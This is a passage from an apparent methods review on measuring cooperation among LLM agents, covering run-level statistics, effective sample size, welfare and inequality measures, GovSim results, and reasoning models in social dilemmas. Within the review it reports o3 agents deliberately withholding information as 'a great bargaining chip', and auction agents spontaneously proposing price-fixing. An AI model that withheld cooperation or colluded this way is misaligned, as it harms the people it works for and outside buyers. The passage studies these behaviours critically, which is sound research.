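2. An agent woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. It could then read, post, send messages, write to its memory or stop.
3. At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the harness saved each agent's persona prompt, memory, conversation history and model settings.
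4. The researchers rebuilt the agents from these files outside the world and gave the copies a set of personality tests. The originals carried on without any trace of the tests in their memories.
5. They ran the same world ten times from the same starting state, for about 700 hours in total.

A copy's test answers may not match how the original behaves among other agents. Alisch and colleagues checked this by restarting a world from its final state and giving one agent the memory and conversation history of another that had fallen silent. The recipient took no action on the platforms in 24 hours, whereas it took 49 in a restart without the transplant. The saved state therefore governed live behaviour, at least in this pair.

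In a second exchange, two active agents swapped memories. Each then wrote with the other's memories, but the posts it received still depended on whom its account followed. A checkpoint of the agents alone omits that information because it is part of the platform. To restart a population, a laboratory also has to save the environment, which in a game includes the state of any shared resource and any undelivered messages.

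### Ten runs of the same world

The ten worlds had the same agents, platforms and fixed copy of an open-weight model. Alisch and colleagues did not fix random seeds, so the worlds differed only through the randomness in the model's replies and the resulting timing of turns. A feature that appears in all ten worlds is therefore unlikely to be a chance result of one run.

Of 37 measures, 32 were stable, meaning that their standard deviation across the worlds was less than 0.71 times their mean. This threshold is fairly generous, but most of the stable measures were well below it, with a median ratio of 0.17 among the 31 that the researchers plotted. The stable measures covered the structure of the contact network, how agents' relationships changed, and how well an agent's language predicted its behaviour. The five unstable measures mostly concerned whether agents preferred partners similar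 to themselves. Their averages were close to zero, so even small differences between worlds were large relative to the mean.

Alisch and colleagues also tested whether the same pairs of agents recurred across worlds. They counted a pair as sustained if it had contact in at least seven consecutive hours. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and about 81 of these were sustained in an average world. Few pairs would recur in several worlds if every pair had the same chance, but two sociable agents will often end up together without any particular affinity. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the partners within each world while keeping each agent's number of partners the same.

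| Pairs sustained in at least | Observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected given each agent's number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 of 10 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 of 10 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Under the simpler comparison, recurrence of pairs in three or more worlds looks almost twice as common as chance would predict, but sociability explains nearly all of the excess. In four or more worlds, 23 pairs recurred, while the stricter comparison predicts about 12. Fewer than one in 400 shuffles produced as many, so something about these particular agents drew them together repeatedly.

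The stricter result held only in the reference configuration of one model and one set of personas. In ten worlds with the same personas but a different model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair recurred in four or more worlds. An excess as large as the original would have produced about 3.7 such pairs, with about a 2% chance of seeing none, so this is evidence against the effect in Llama 4 Scout. Three other sets of personas, with five worlds each, also showed no excess. That is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not reliably detect the effect in random sets of five of their original ten worlds either.

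The Llama 4 Scout worlds also show that one run can mislead. In the reference worlds, two agents were more likely to form a sustained pair if their first messages expressed similar and unusually strong emotions. The first Llama 4 Scout world seemed to confirm this, since such agents formed pairs at 1.39 times the usual rate. Over all ten worlds, the ratio was 1.04, indistinguishable from no effect.

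### Why agents in one run are not independent

Suppose all four agents in a public goods game contribute nothing in the last round. Each may have decided separately to free-ride, or one agent's decision to free-ride in round 2 may have led the other three to copy or punish it until nobody contributed. In the second case, the four zeros have a single cause, so counting them as four observations exaggerates the evidence.

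Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a simulated computer network. A million data packets from one simulation are one experimental unit observed a million times, because they all passed through the same network under the same conditions. The remedy is to use the level at which the experiment starts afresh as the unit of analysis, which for a population of agents is the run. The researcher summarises each run by one number, such as its cooperation rate, and compares those numbers.

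Runs of the same set-up are independent samples of that set-up only. If every agent uses the same model, a hundred runs provide good evidence about that model but none about others, as Alisch and colleagues' results with Llama 4 Scout show.

Interaction can remove nearly all the variety of opinion in a group. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), groups of 25 agents discussed contested topics such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds, starting with stances spread evenly from strongly against to strongly for. In 53 of 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. In 21 of those 53, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme, so asking all of them their opinion gave no more information than asking one.

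### Controls without interaction

Agents may also change for reasons unrelated to the other agents. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, built a test called SocCogEval to separate these causes. Each run had eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B. The copies had identical instructions, but in most conditions each also received one of two private briefs, which emphasised different priorities. The agents then discussed how to divide a budget, which was a $10 million community grant in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to help a company adapt to AI in the Riverton scenario.

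The main outcome was personality drift, rather than anything to do with the budget. Before and after the discussion, each agent answered a ten-item questionnaire that scores five personality traits from 1 to 5. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores. One Riverton agent's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4 to 3.5, while its other scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1.5.

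| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Conversation without briefs | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Briefs and 30 rounds of writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Neither briefs nor conversation | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In the conversation conditions shown here, agents talked only within their own group of four. Another condition had seven runs in which all eight agents received the same brief and could talk to anyone. This condition changed both the briefs and the groups, so Zheng and colleagues used it only for description.

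Agents that received briefs but never interacted still drifted by about 0.7, because the model's questionnaire answers varied randomly between occasions. Without this control, a researcher might have attributed the whole drift of 1.68 to conversation. The difference in drift between conversation and briefs alone was 0.917 in Greenfield (*p* = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (*p* = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. Random answering does not explain this effect, because when Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with the randomness switched off, the drift without interaction fell to exactly zero and the differences rose to 1.23 and 1.09.

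The no-interaction control shows that 30 rounds of conversation changed the agents, but those rounds also gave them a long history of text to read. To account for this, agents in the solo condition reasoned about the budget in private, reconsidered and wrote down their current views, with as many model calls as in the conversations (720 per run). Solo writing raised drift above the briefs-only level by 0.69 in Greenfield and 0.71 in Riverton, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. The remaining differences between conversation and solo writing, 0.23 (*p* = 0.14) and 0.20 (*p* = 0.39), were not statistically clear. The data are consistent with no social effect, but in each scenario they are also consistent with one about half as large as the total shift.

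Most of the shift also occurs in agents that have nobody to talk to, so the paper's title attributes more to social interaction than the experiment can support. Solo agents made the same number of calls as agents in conversation, but nobody can check whether they wrote the same amount, because the earlier conversation runs did not save token counts.

Fadel and colleagues also used a solo control and still found a clear social effect. They paired each group run with a run in which the same agents started from the same first-round statements but saw only their own earlier replies. The solo agents lost an average of 44% of the variance in their stances, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. The groups lost between 70% and 86%, depending on who could read whom, and ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs. These comparisons are not fully independent,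 since they share solo runs and starting populations, but the pattern is too strong for that overlap to explain.

It makes sense that the two studies differ. Fadel and colleagues measured opinions on the topic the agents were debating, which other agents' arguments could directly influence. The other study's personality questionnaire was unrelated to the conversations.

For cooperation, the equivalent problem is explaining why contributions decline over the rounds. The agents may be responding to free-riders, or the decline may be an effect of their prompts getting longer. A laboratory could test these explanations by showing some agents the contributions recorded in a different run. Those agents would see a realistic history of the same length, but their actions would not affect it.

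### Effective sample size

The more similar agents in the same run are, the fewer independent observations they provide. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity as the share of total variance that lies between runs. It is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if all agents in a run are identical.

The mean of *n* independent observations with variance *σ*² has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. With *k* runs of *m* agents each, the correlations within runs raise the variance of the mean to *σ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)/(*km*). The effective sample size is the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise mean:

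effective sample size = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 8 runs of 8 agents and a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same run, the effective number of independent observations is 64 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 64 / 4.5, or about 14. A researcher who treats the 64 agents as independent would report an error margin less than half as wide as it should be.

The formula also implies that larger populations are a poor substitute for more runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample from one run cannot exceed two independent agents, however many agents the run contains. Eight runs of a thousand agents give an effective sample of just under 16, while sixteen runs of eight agents give 28. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to the answers of a single team after its members have communicated, but allows the correlation to fall as the team grows. If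 the correlation falls, the maximum effective sample per run is higher, so a laboratory should estimate the correlation at the population size it uses.

A correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. In SocCogEval, Zheng and colleagues' highest estimate for personality drift was 0.129, from a condition without interaction, where 40 agents had an effective sample size of 21. The estimates in the two conversation conditions were −0.079 and 0.034. On this measure, conversation changed the agents without making those in the same run detectably more alike. However, estimates from five to eight runs are imprecise, and the correlation can be very different for other outcomes, such as the opinions in Fadel and colleagues' groups. Analysing whole runs is safer because it does not require an estimate of the correlation.

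The choice of unit of observation can decide whether a result counts as significant. In Riverton, drift was 0.65 higher with briefs and conversation than with neither. This difference has *p* = 0.002 if each agent is treated as an observation, and *p* = 0.054 if each run is, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### How many runs are enough

With very few runs, even complete separation between two conditions cannot reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In one check, Zheng and colleagues switched off the module that condensed conversations into memories. In Greenfield, the three runs with briefs and conversation had mean drifts of 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19, all higher than those of the three runs with neither (0.94, 0.69 and 0.69).

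To carry out an exact permutation test, a researcher lists all 20 ways of dividing the six results into two sets of three and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The observed division gives the largest possible difference, and so does the same division with the two labels swapped. A two-sided test counts both, so *p* = 2/20 = 0.10, which is the lowest value that three runs against three can give. Treating the agents as independent gives a *p* of about 0.00000006 for the same data.

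| Runs in each condition | Possible divisions | Lowest two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

A t-test comparing three runs with three others can produce a smaller p-value, but only by assuming that the results are normally distributed, which nobody can verify from three runs.

The table gives the minimum number of runs for a complete separation. When results vary a lot between runs, researchers need many more. *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a supply chain in which agents order goods from one another, and measures how much swings in demand grow along the chain. The researchers repeated some games with identical prompts, seeds and settings. For one model and seed, the factory's figure was 6.9 in the first game and 113.4 in the repeat. No calls failed in either game, so the difference came only from the model's sampling.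 A fire in the supply chain appeared to make hardly any difference to the factory's swings in the first set of games, but appeared to make them about six times as large in the second. The researchers conclude that claims about how a particular model responds to a disruption need many more than three seeds.

Some well-known simulations have had only one run per condition. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the company Emergence AI ran its simulated society once for each model it tested. All ten agents in the run with the model Grok died within four days, but we cannot tell from a single run how much of this was chance. The follow-up experiments used three to five runs per condition.

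*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) went further, with 30 runs of a simulated online forum. It argues for repeated runs because small early events can send a population down different paths, which makes the variation between runs a finding that an average would hide. If a population cooperates fully in half its runs and collapses in the other half, the average cooperation rate of 50% describes none of the runs. Researchers should therefore publish the result of every run. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting checklist for simulations with language-model agents, has separate entries for the number of runs, the unit over which researchers calculated the variance, and any non-social controls.

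If the laboratory runs the declared public goods game five times with the goal sentence and five times without it, each version yields 200 contributions from 20 agents but only five independent observations, one per run. That is enough to detect a difference if the results of the two sets of runs barely overlap. Detecting a smaller difference would require more runs, and adding agents or rounds to the existing runs would help little.

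## Measuring cooperation in a group

Analysing whole runs means reducing each run to a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can change how a group is judged. Agents can cooperate in every decision and still earn much less than they could have. They can also earn the highest possible total while one of them gets nothing.

### Cooperation rate and welfare efficiency

The cooperation rate is the number of cooperative decisions divided by the total number of decisions. When agents choose how much to contribute, researchers can instead use the average contribution as a share of the endowment. A rate of 50% may then mean that every agent gives half or that half the agents give everything.

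Welfare efficiency measures payoffs. If *W* is the group's total payoff, and *W*min and *W*max are the lowest and highest totals that any combination of choices could produce, then

welfare efficiency = (*W* − *W*min) / (*W*max − *W*min)

The CoopEval score is similar, but its zero is the payoff when everyone defects, which is not always the worst outcome.

Two games with four players show how the measures relate. In the first, a public goods game, each player has 1 point to keep or contribute, and the experimenter doubles the fund and splits it equally among all four. With two contributors, every player receives 1 point from the fund, so each contributor ends with 1 point and each free-rider with 2. The total is 6, compared with a worst total of 4 (nobody contributes) and a best of 8 (everybody does), so efficiency is (6 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.5. The cooperation rate is also 0.5. The two measures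 are always equal in this game because each contribution adds exactly 1 point to the total.

The second game has a threshold. Cooperating costs 1 point, and if at least two players cooperate, all four receive 2 points.

| Cooperators | Payoff per cooperator | Payoff per other player | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6/7 |
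| 4 | 1 | – | 4 | 5/7 |

Two cooperators are enough, so the third and fourth each give up 1 point without benefiting the group. The group scores 1 with two cooperators but only 5/7 when all four cooperate. A single cooperator leaves the group worse off than none. Ranking these outcomes by cooperation rate alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

With two cooperators, both games have the same cooperation rate and give the players 1, 1, 2 and 2 points. But efficiency is 0.5 in the public goods game and 1 in the other, because the group could have earned a higher total only in the public goods game. Researchers therefore have to work out the highest and lowest possible totals for their own game before they can interpret a payoff.

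### Inequality of payoffs

Efficiency doesn't depend on who gets the points. In CoopEval's trust game, the players get 10 points each if the first invests and the second shares. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. The total is 20 and efficiency is 1 in both cases.

The Gini coefficient captures the difference. It adds up the absolute payoff differences over all ordered pairs of agents and divides by the total payoff:

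Gini = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n* Σ*ᵢ* *xᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of agents and *xᵢ* is the payoff of agent *i*. The coefficient is 0 when all payoffs are equal and (*n* − 1)/*n* when one agent has everything. In the trust game, it is 0 for the shared outcome. For the other outcome, it is 0.5, the maximum for two players. For payoffs of 1, 1, 2 and 2, it is 8/48, or about 0.17.

The Gini coefficient depends on where the payoff scale's zero point is. If the experimenter gives each of those four players 10 extra points, the differences between them stay the same but the coefficient falls to 0.02. Negative payoffs can make it meaningless, as in the threshold game with a lone cooperator, where the formula gives −0.75. Gini coefficients from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same endowments, and researchers should publish the payoffs themselves when a study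 involves losses. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the richer agents gained at the poorer ones' expense. Showing that requires comparing particular agents' payoffs with a benchmark.

### Sustaining a shared resource

When agents share a resource that regrows, how long the resource lasts matters as well as how much they take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced measures of both, along with the GovSim benchmark. In GovSim's fishery scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see one another's catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months. The pasture and river scenarios use the same arithmetic.

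The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch after which the stock can regrow to its current size. For a stock that doubles, it is half the stock, so a full lake supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. The main measures are:

- survival time = the last month in which the stock is above 5 tons
- survival rate = runs that last all 12 months / all runs
- efficiency = total catch / (12 × 50 tons), with a maximum of 1
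- equality = 1 − Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches

A fifth measure, over-usage, is the share of individual catches that exceed the threshold. The formula as printed compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group, so five agents could each take 20 tons and empty the lake without any catch counting as excessive. Anyone who reuses the measure should state whether they divided the threshold by the number of agents.

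Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each scenario. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 26.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 48.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 94.4% |

The Claude 3 Haiku agents destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, but they divided it almost as evenly as the GPT-4o agents did. Their efficiency was 16.7% rather than zero because emptying a full lake yields 100 of the 600 tons available over a year. The best survival rate, 53.3%, was 8 of 15 runs.

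These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Researchers still build on the benchmark, but they have changed what "survival" means. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussions and reports the share of the 12 rounds for which the resource lasts. A group that always lasted six rounds would score 50% on this measure but 0% on the original survival rate. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), survival means that all five members of the community stay alive. Letting agents write their own rules raised this survival rate by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when scarcity was fatal.

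In that study's harshest setting, the harvest alone cannot support all five agents, so losing one does not necessarily mean that cooperation failed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) addresses this problem by calculating whether a planner who controlled everyone's use could sustain the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) drops another of GovSim's assumptions, that all agents have equal rights, and lets one agent seize whatever remains in the pool. An unequal catch in that setting may be due to the rules as much as to the agents' restraint.

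*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five GovSim measures into one weighted score that emphasises survival and low over-usage. This makes conditions easier to rank, but Piatti and colleagues had good reason to report the measures separately, because a group can do well on one and terribly on another, as in Claude 3 Haiku's results.

### Unwilling or unable to cooperate

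Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to models failing to foresee how their catches would affect the group. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because both greedy and incompetent agents can empty a lake. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates greed from incompetence with a task in which agents lose nothing by helping.

Ten agents, all running the same model, work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of 100 pieces of information. A public directory lists who holds which piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Senders keep a copy of whatever they send. Only the agent that submits a task earns money from it, but all agents are instructed to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate. These instructions push towards cooperation much more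 strongly than a neutral baseline would, which makes any withholding more striking.

To find the best achievable result, the researchers wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece from every holder, answers all requests truthfully and submits tasks as soon as they are complete. Since pieces requested in one round allow a submission in the next, each of the ten agents should finish its two tasks about ten times, for a total of about 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because pieces spread through the group, so later tasks needed fewer requests. This perfect-play result serves as *W*max in a setting too complicated for a payoff table.

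The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. If the system makes all the requests, a shortfall suggests that agents are not sending what others need. If the system answers all the requests, a shortfall suggests that agents are not asking for the right pieces or not submitting their work. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

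| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both do badly without intervention. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers requests but fails at organising its own work. The o3 agents do their own work almost perfectly once they have the information they need, but they don't send one another enough. Their private notes support this reading, since 39.3% contain explicit plans to withhold or bargain, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers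 gave senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the ceiling.

The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. With nothing automated, its agents answered 94.6% of requests and reached half the ceiling. When requests were automated, they answered only 17.2%, although agents unwilling to cooperate should have answered few requests in both conditions. The automated system sends requests to the listed holders every round, and the volume of messages may have changed o3-mini's behavior. Yadav and colleagues count the model among those that fail to cooperate, but the result may partly be an effect of the test.

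The reported correlation between general capability and performance was weak (0.16), but eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated. A more capable model can do worse, since o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

The o3 result fits an earlier, much-cited finding about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly. Each model played 100 one-shot games of each kind. The table shows how often the models cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

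| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The last row comes closest, and its drop is small. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision into steps, and using 15 steps cut its cooperation in the public goods game from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence of reasoning's effect because the model stays the same. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the steps were partly an instruction to defect.

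Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether earnings are compared within groups or between them.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with seven agents over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. The agents could also join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish one another, so the experiment did not measure cooperation without such a mechanism. Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview contributed 9.2.

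The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Measured by contributions alone, it became more cooperative with more reasoning, contributing 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But its average payoff per round fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then to 37.0, which is less than the 40 tokens that agents earn if nobody contributes. Punishment probably explains much of the loss, because each punishment token costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort.

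Later models weaken the general claim. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on ten cooperation games, mostly over ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1, at 36.6%, cooperated slightly more than V3, at 31.0%. Cooperation varied far more between models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that range comes from the design, because Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models faced only scripted opponents, while the smaller models also played one another. This difference in opponents does not affect the comparisons with and without thinking.

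de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found that newer reasoning models discriminate more sharply between partners. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous opponents and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated with the generous opponents only 74.4% of the time.

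The same study included a "harmony game", in which a player always does best for itself by cooperating. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, whereas the newer reasoning models always did. Some of the older models' apparent selfishness was therefore probably confusion. But the reasoning models also differ from the older ones in training data and size. They kept most of their advantage in the harmony game when de Melo and colleagues cut their thinking time, so reasoning at the moment of decision cannot fully explain it.

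In one-shot dilemmas, by contrast, the recent models in CoopEval defected whether or not they reasoned first. The gap that Li and Shirado found between models with and without reasoning may have closed mainly because those without it stopped cooperating by default. The wording of the prompt also affects cooperation. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 of Li and Shirado's public goods games but only about one time in five in CoopEval's, even though a contributed point returned half a point in both. CoopEval told agents to maximise their own points and asked them for probabilities rather than a single choice.

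Removing reasoning can also make results vary widely between runs. *The Memory Curse* tested Llama 4 Scout without reasoning. In one dilemma in the paper's appendix, the model was shown 80 past rounds and cooperated 66.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 46.9 percentage points across three runs. Two runs of nearly full cooperation and one of almost none would produce about those figures.

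It is also unclear whether more reasoning makes a model greedier. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a model during training that rewarded groups for their collective results. In a stag hunt, later versions reasoned at greater length and coordinated less. They mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often than earlier versions did, but mentioned self-interest no more often. In the public goods game, contributions peaked at training step 100, collapsed by step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout.

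In one-shot games, several reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 cooperated much less than their non-reasoning counterparts. This evidence is too limited to support a general rule that reasoning makes models uncooperative. The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, already have successors.

### Group averages and individual behaviour

A group of agents can match the average cooperation rate of a human group even when the individual agents behave differently from the individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 points for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and nothing otherwise. One network was a regular grid of 625 players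 with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In a control condition, the experimenters reshuffled the connections every round.

The table shows the average cooperation rate of individual players, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
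| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' average cooperation rates differed from the human ones by 4 to 9 percentage points, and cooperation in both populations fell early and then levelled off. But in three of the four conditions, the agents were much more alike than the people were. According to the study, they also responded differently from people to their neighbours' previous choices. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought some of the fluctuations closer to the human data, but the agents' decision rules still didn't match people's.

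The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid and continued with Llama 4 because its average level of cooperation was closest to the human one. The other eight produced markedly different levels, so even the agreement in averages shows only that one model can resemble people in this respect, and is little evidence about language models in general.

Variation between agents matters in a baseline of AI agents, even though their resemblance to people does not. A cooperation rate of 30% could come from agents that each cooperate 30% of the time, or from a group in which three in ten always cooperate and the rest never do. In the second group, the others can easily exploit the consistent cooperators. Publishing each agent's cooperation rate alongside the average takes almost no extra work and distinguishes the two cases.

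### When cooperation harms outsiders

All the measures so far cover only the agents in the game, so they would score a price-fixing cartel as a success. Economists who study pricing algorithms place the sellers' average profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn in the equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if they set prices as one company. The index has the same form as welfare efficiency but counts only the sellers, so a value of 1 means that they earn the full monopoly profit, usually at a heavy loss to buyers.

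In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sellers each earn 1 under competition and 3 under the cartel, so the index is 1 if both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, they earn 5 and 0. Their average of 2.5 gives an index of 0.75, even though no agreement held. A high index is therefore a reason to look at the individual prices and messages, not proof of collusion by itself.

Letting agents exchange messages can greatly increase cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), reasoning models that never cooperated in a public goods game coordinated perfectly once they could talk beforehand. Among competing sellers, such communication is a hazard because they could use it to collude.

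*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an auction with an optional messaging channel. Three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, submitted sealed bids and asking prices over eight rounds. When a bid and an asking price matched, the trade took place at the midpoint. The instructions told each agent to maximise its cumulative profit and explained how to send messages, but didn't suggest any use for them.

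With every model tested, agents used the channel to propose minimum prices, and some took turns winning the profitable trades. One wrote to another seller: "No undercutting ensures clearing at bidmax=63." Another model, o3, read the logs and rated each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games with a rating of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

The ranking looks quite different from the one in the dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but a later release reached 71% in the auction. GPT-4o reached only 23%, although it had cooperated 95% of the time in the dilemma. The auction lasted several rounds and allowed messages, so joining a cartel could increase an agent's own profit, which one-shot cooperation could not do. A model that defects in a one-shot game may still collude readily in a setting like this.

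The experiment shows that agents will propose price-fixing without being told to, but not how much this cost buyers. The ratings depend on o3's judgement, although o3 was also one of the models tested (it scored 51%), and they describe what agents wrote more than what happened to prices. The post reports no profit index and no games without messages, so there is no baseline price for comparison.

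The post reports games in which agents with the same role could not message each other. Some sellers then made arrangements with buyers, such as an ask of 40 and a bid of 64 that produced a price of 52. The post counts these as collusion too, but a buyer and a seller who settle on a price may just be bargaining. Whether anyone was harmed depends on how the arrangements affected the rival traders they shut out. To find out, a laboratory would need to run the same auctions with the channel open and closed, and record the profits of all six agents in both cases.

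## Measuring exploitation between agents

An agent's low payoff does not by itself show that a partner took advantage of its cooperation, because the agent may instead have played badly or been unlucky. Sabotage between agents with conflicting tasks can also be harmful without being exploitation, because it need not depend on the victim's cooperation or trust. A test for exploitation has to start with the choice of benchmark, since the same run can count as exploitation under one benchmark but not under another.

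### Choosing a benchmark

Suppose we have two records of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Course of play | Both cooperate for 4 rounds, X defects on a cooperating Y for 3, both defect for 3 | X and Y take turns defecting while the other cooperates |
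| Payoffs of X and Y | 30 and 15 | 25 and 25 |
| Welfare efficiency | 0.625 | 0.75 |

In Record A, X earns 4 × 3 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 30 points and Y earns 4 × 3 + 0 + 3 × 1 = 15. Whether X exploited Y depends on what we compare these totals with.

| Benchmark | Benchmark payoff per player | Y's result | X's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: both defect in all ten rounds | 10 | 5 above | 20 above |
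| Kept promises: both had promised to cooperate throughout | 30 | 15 below | Equal |
| Equal split of the points they earned | 22.5 | 7.5 below | 7.5 above |
| Equilibrium, rounds 5 to 7 only | 3 | 3 below | 12 above |

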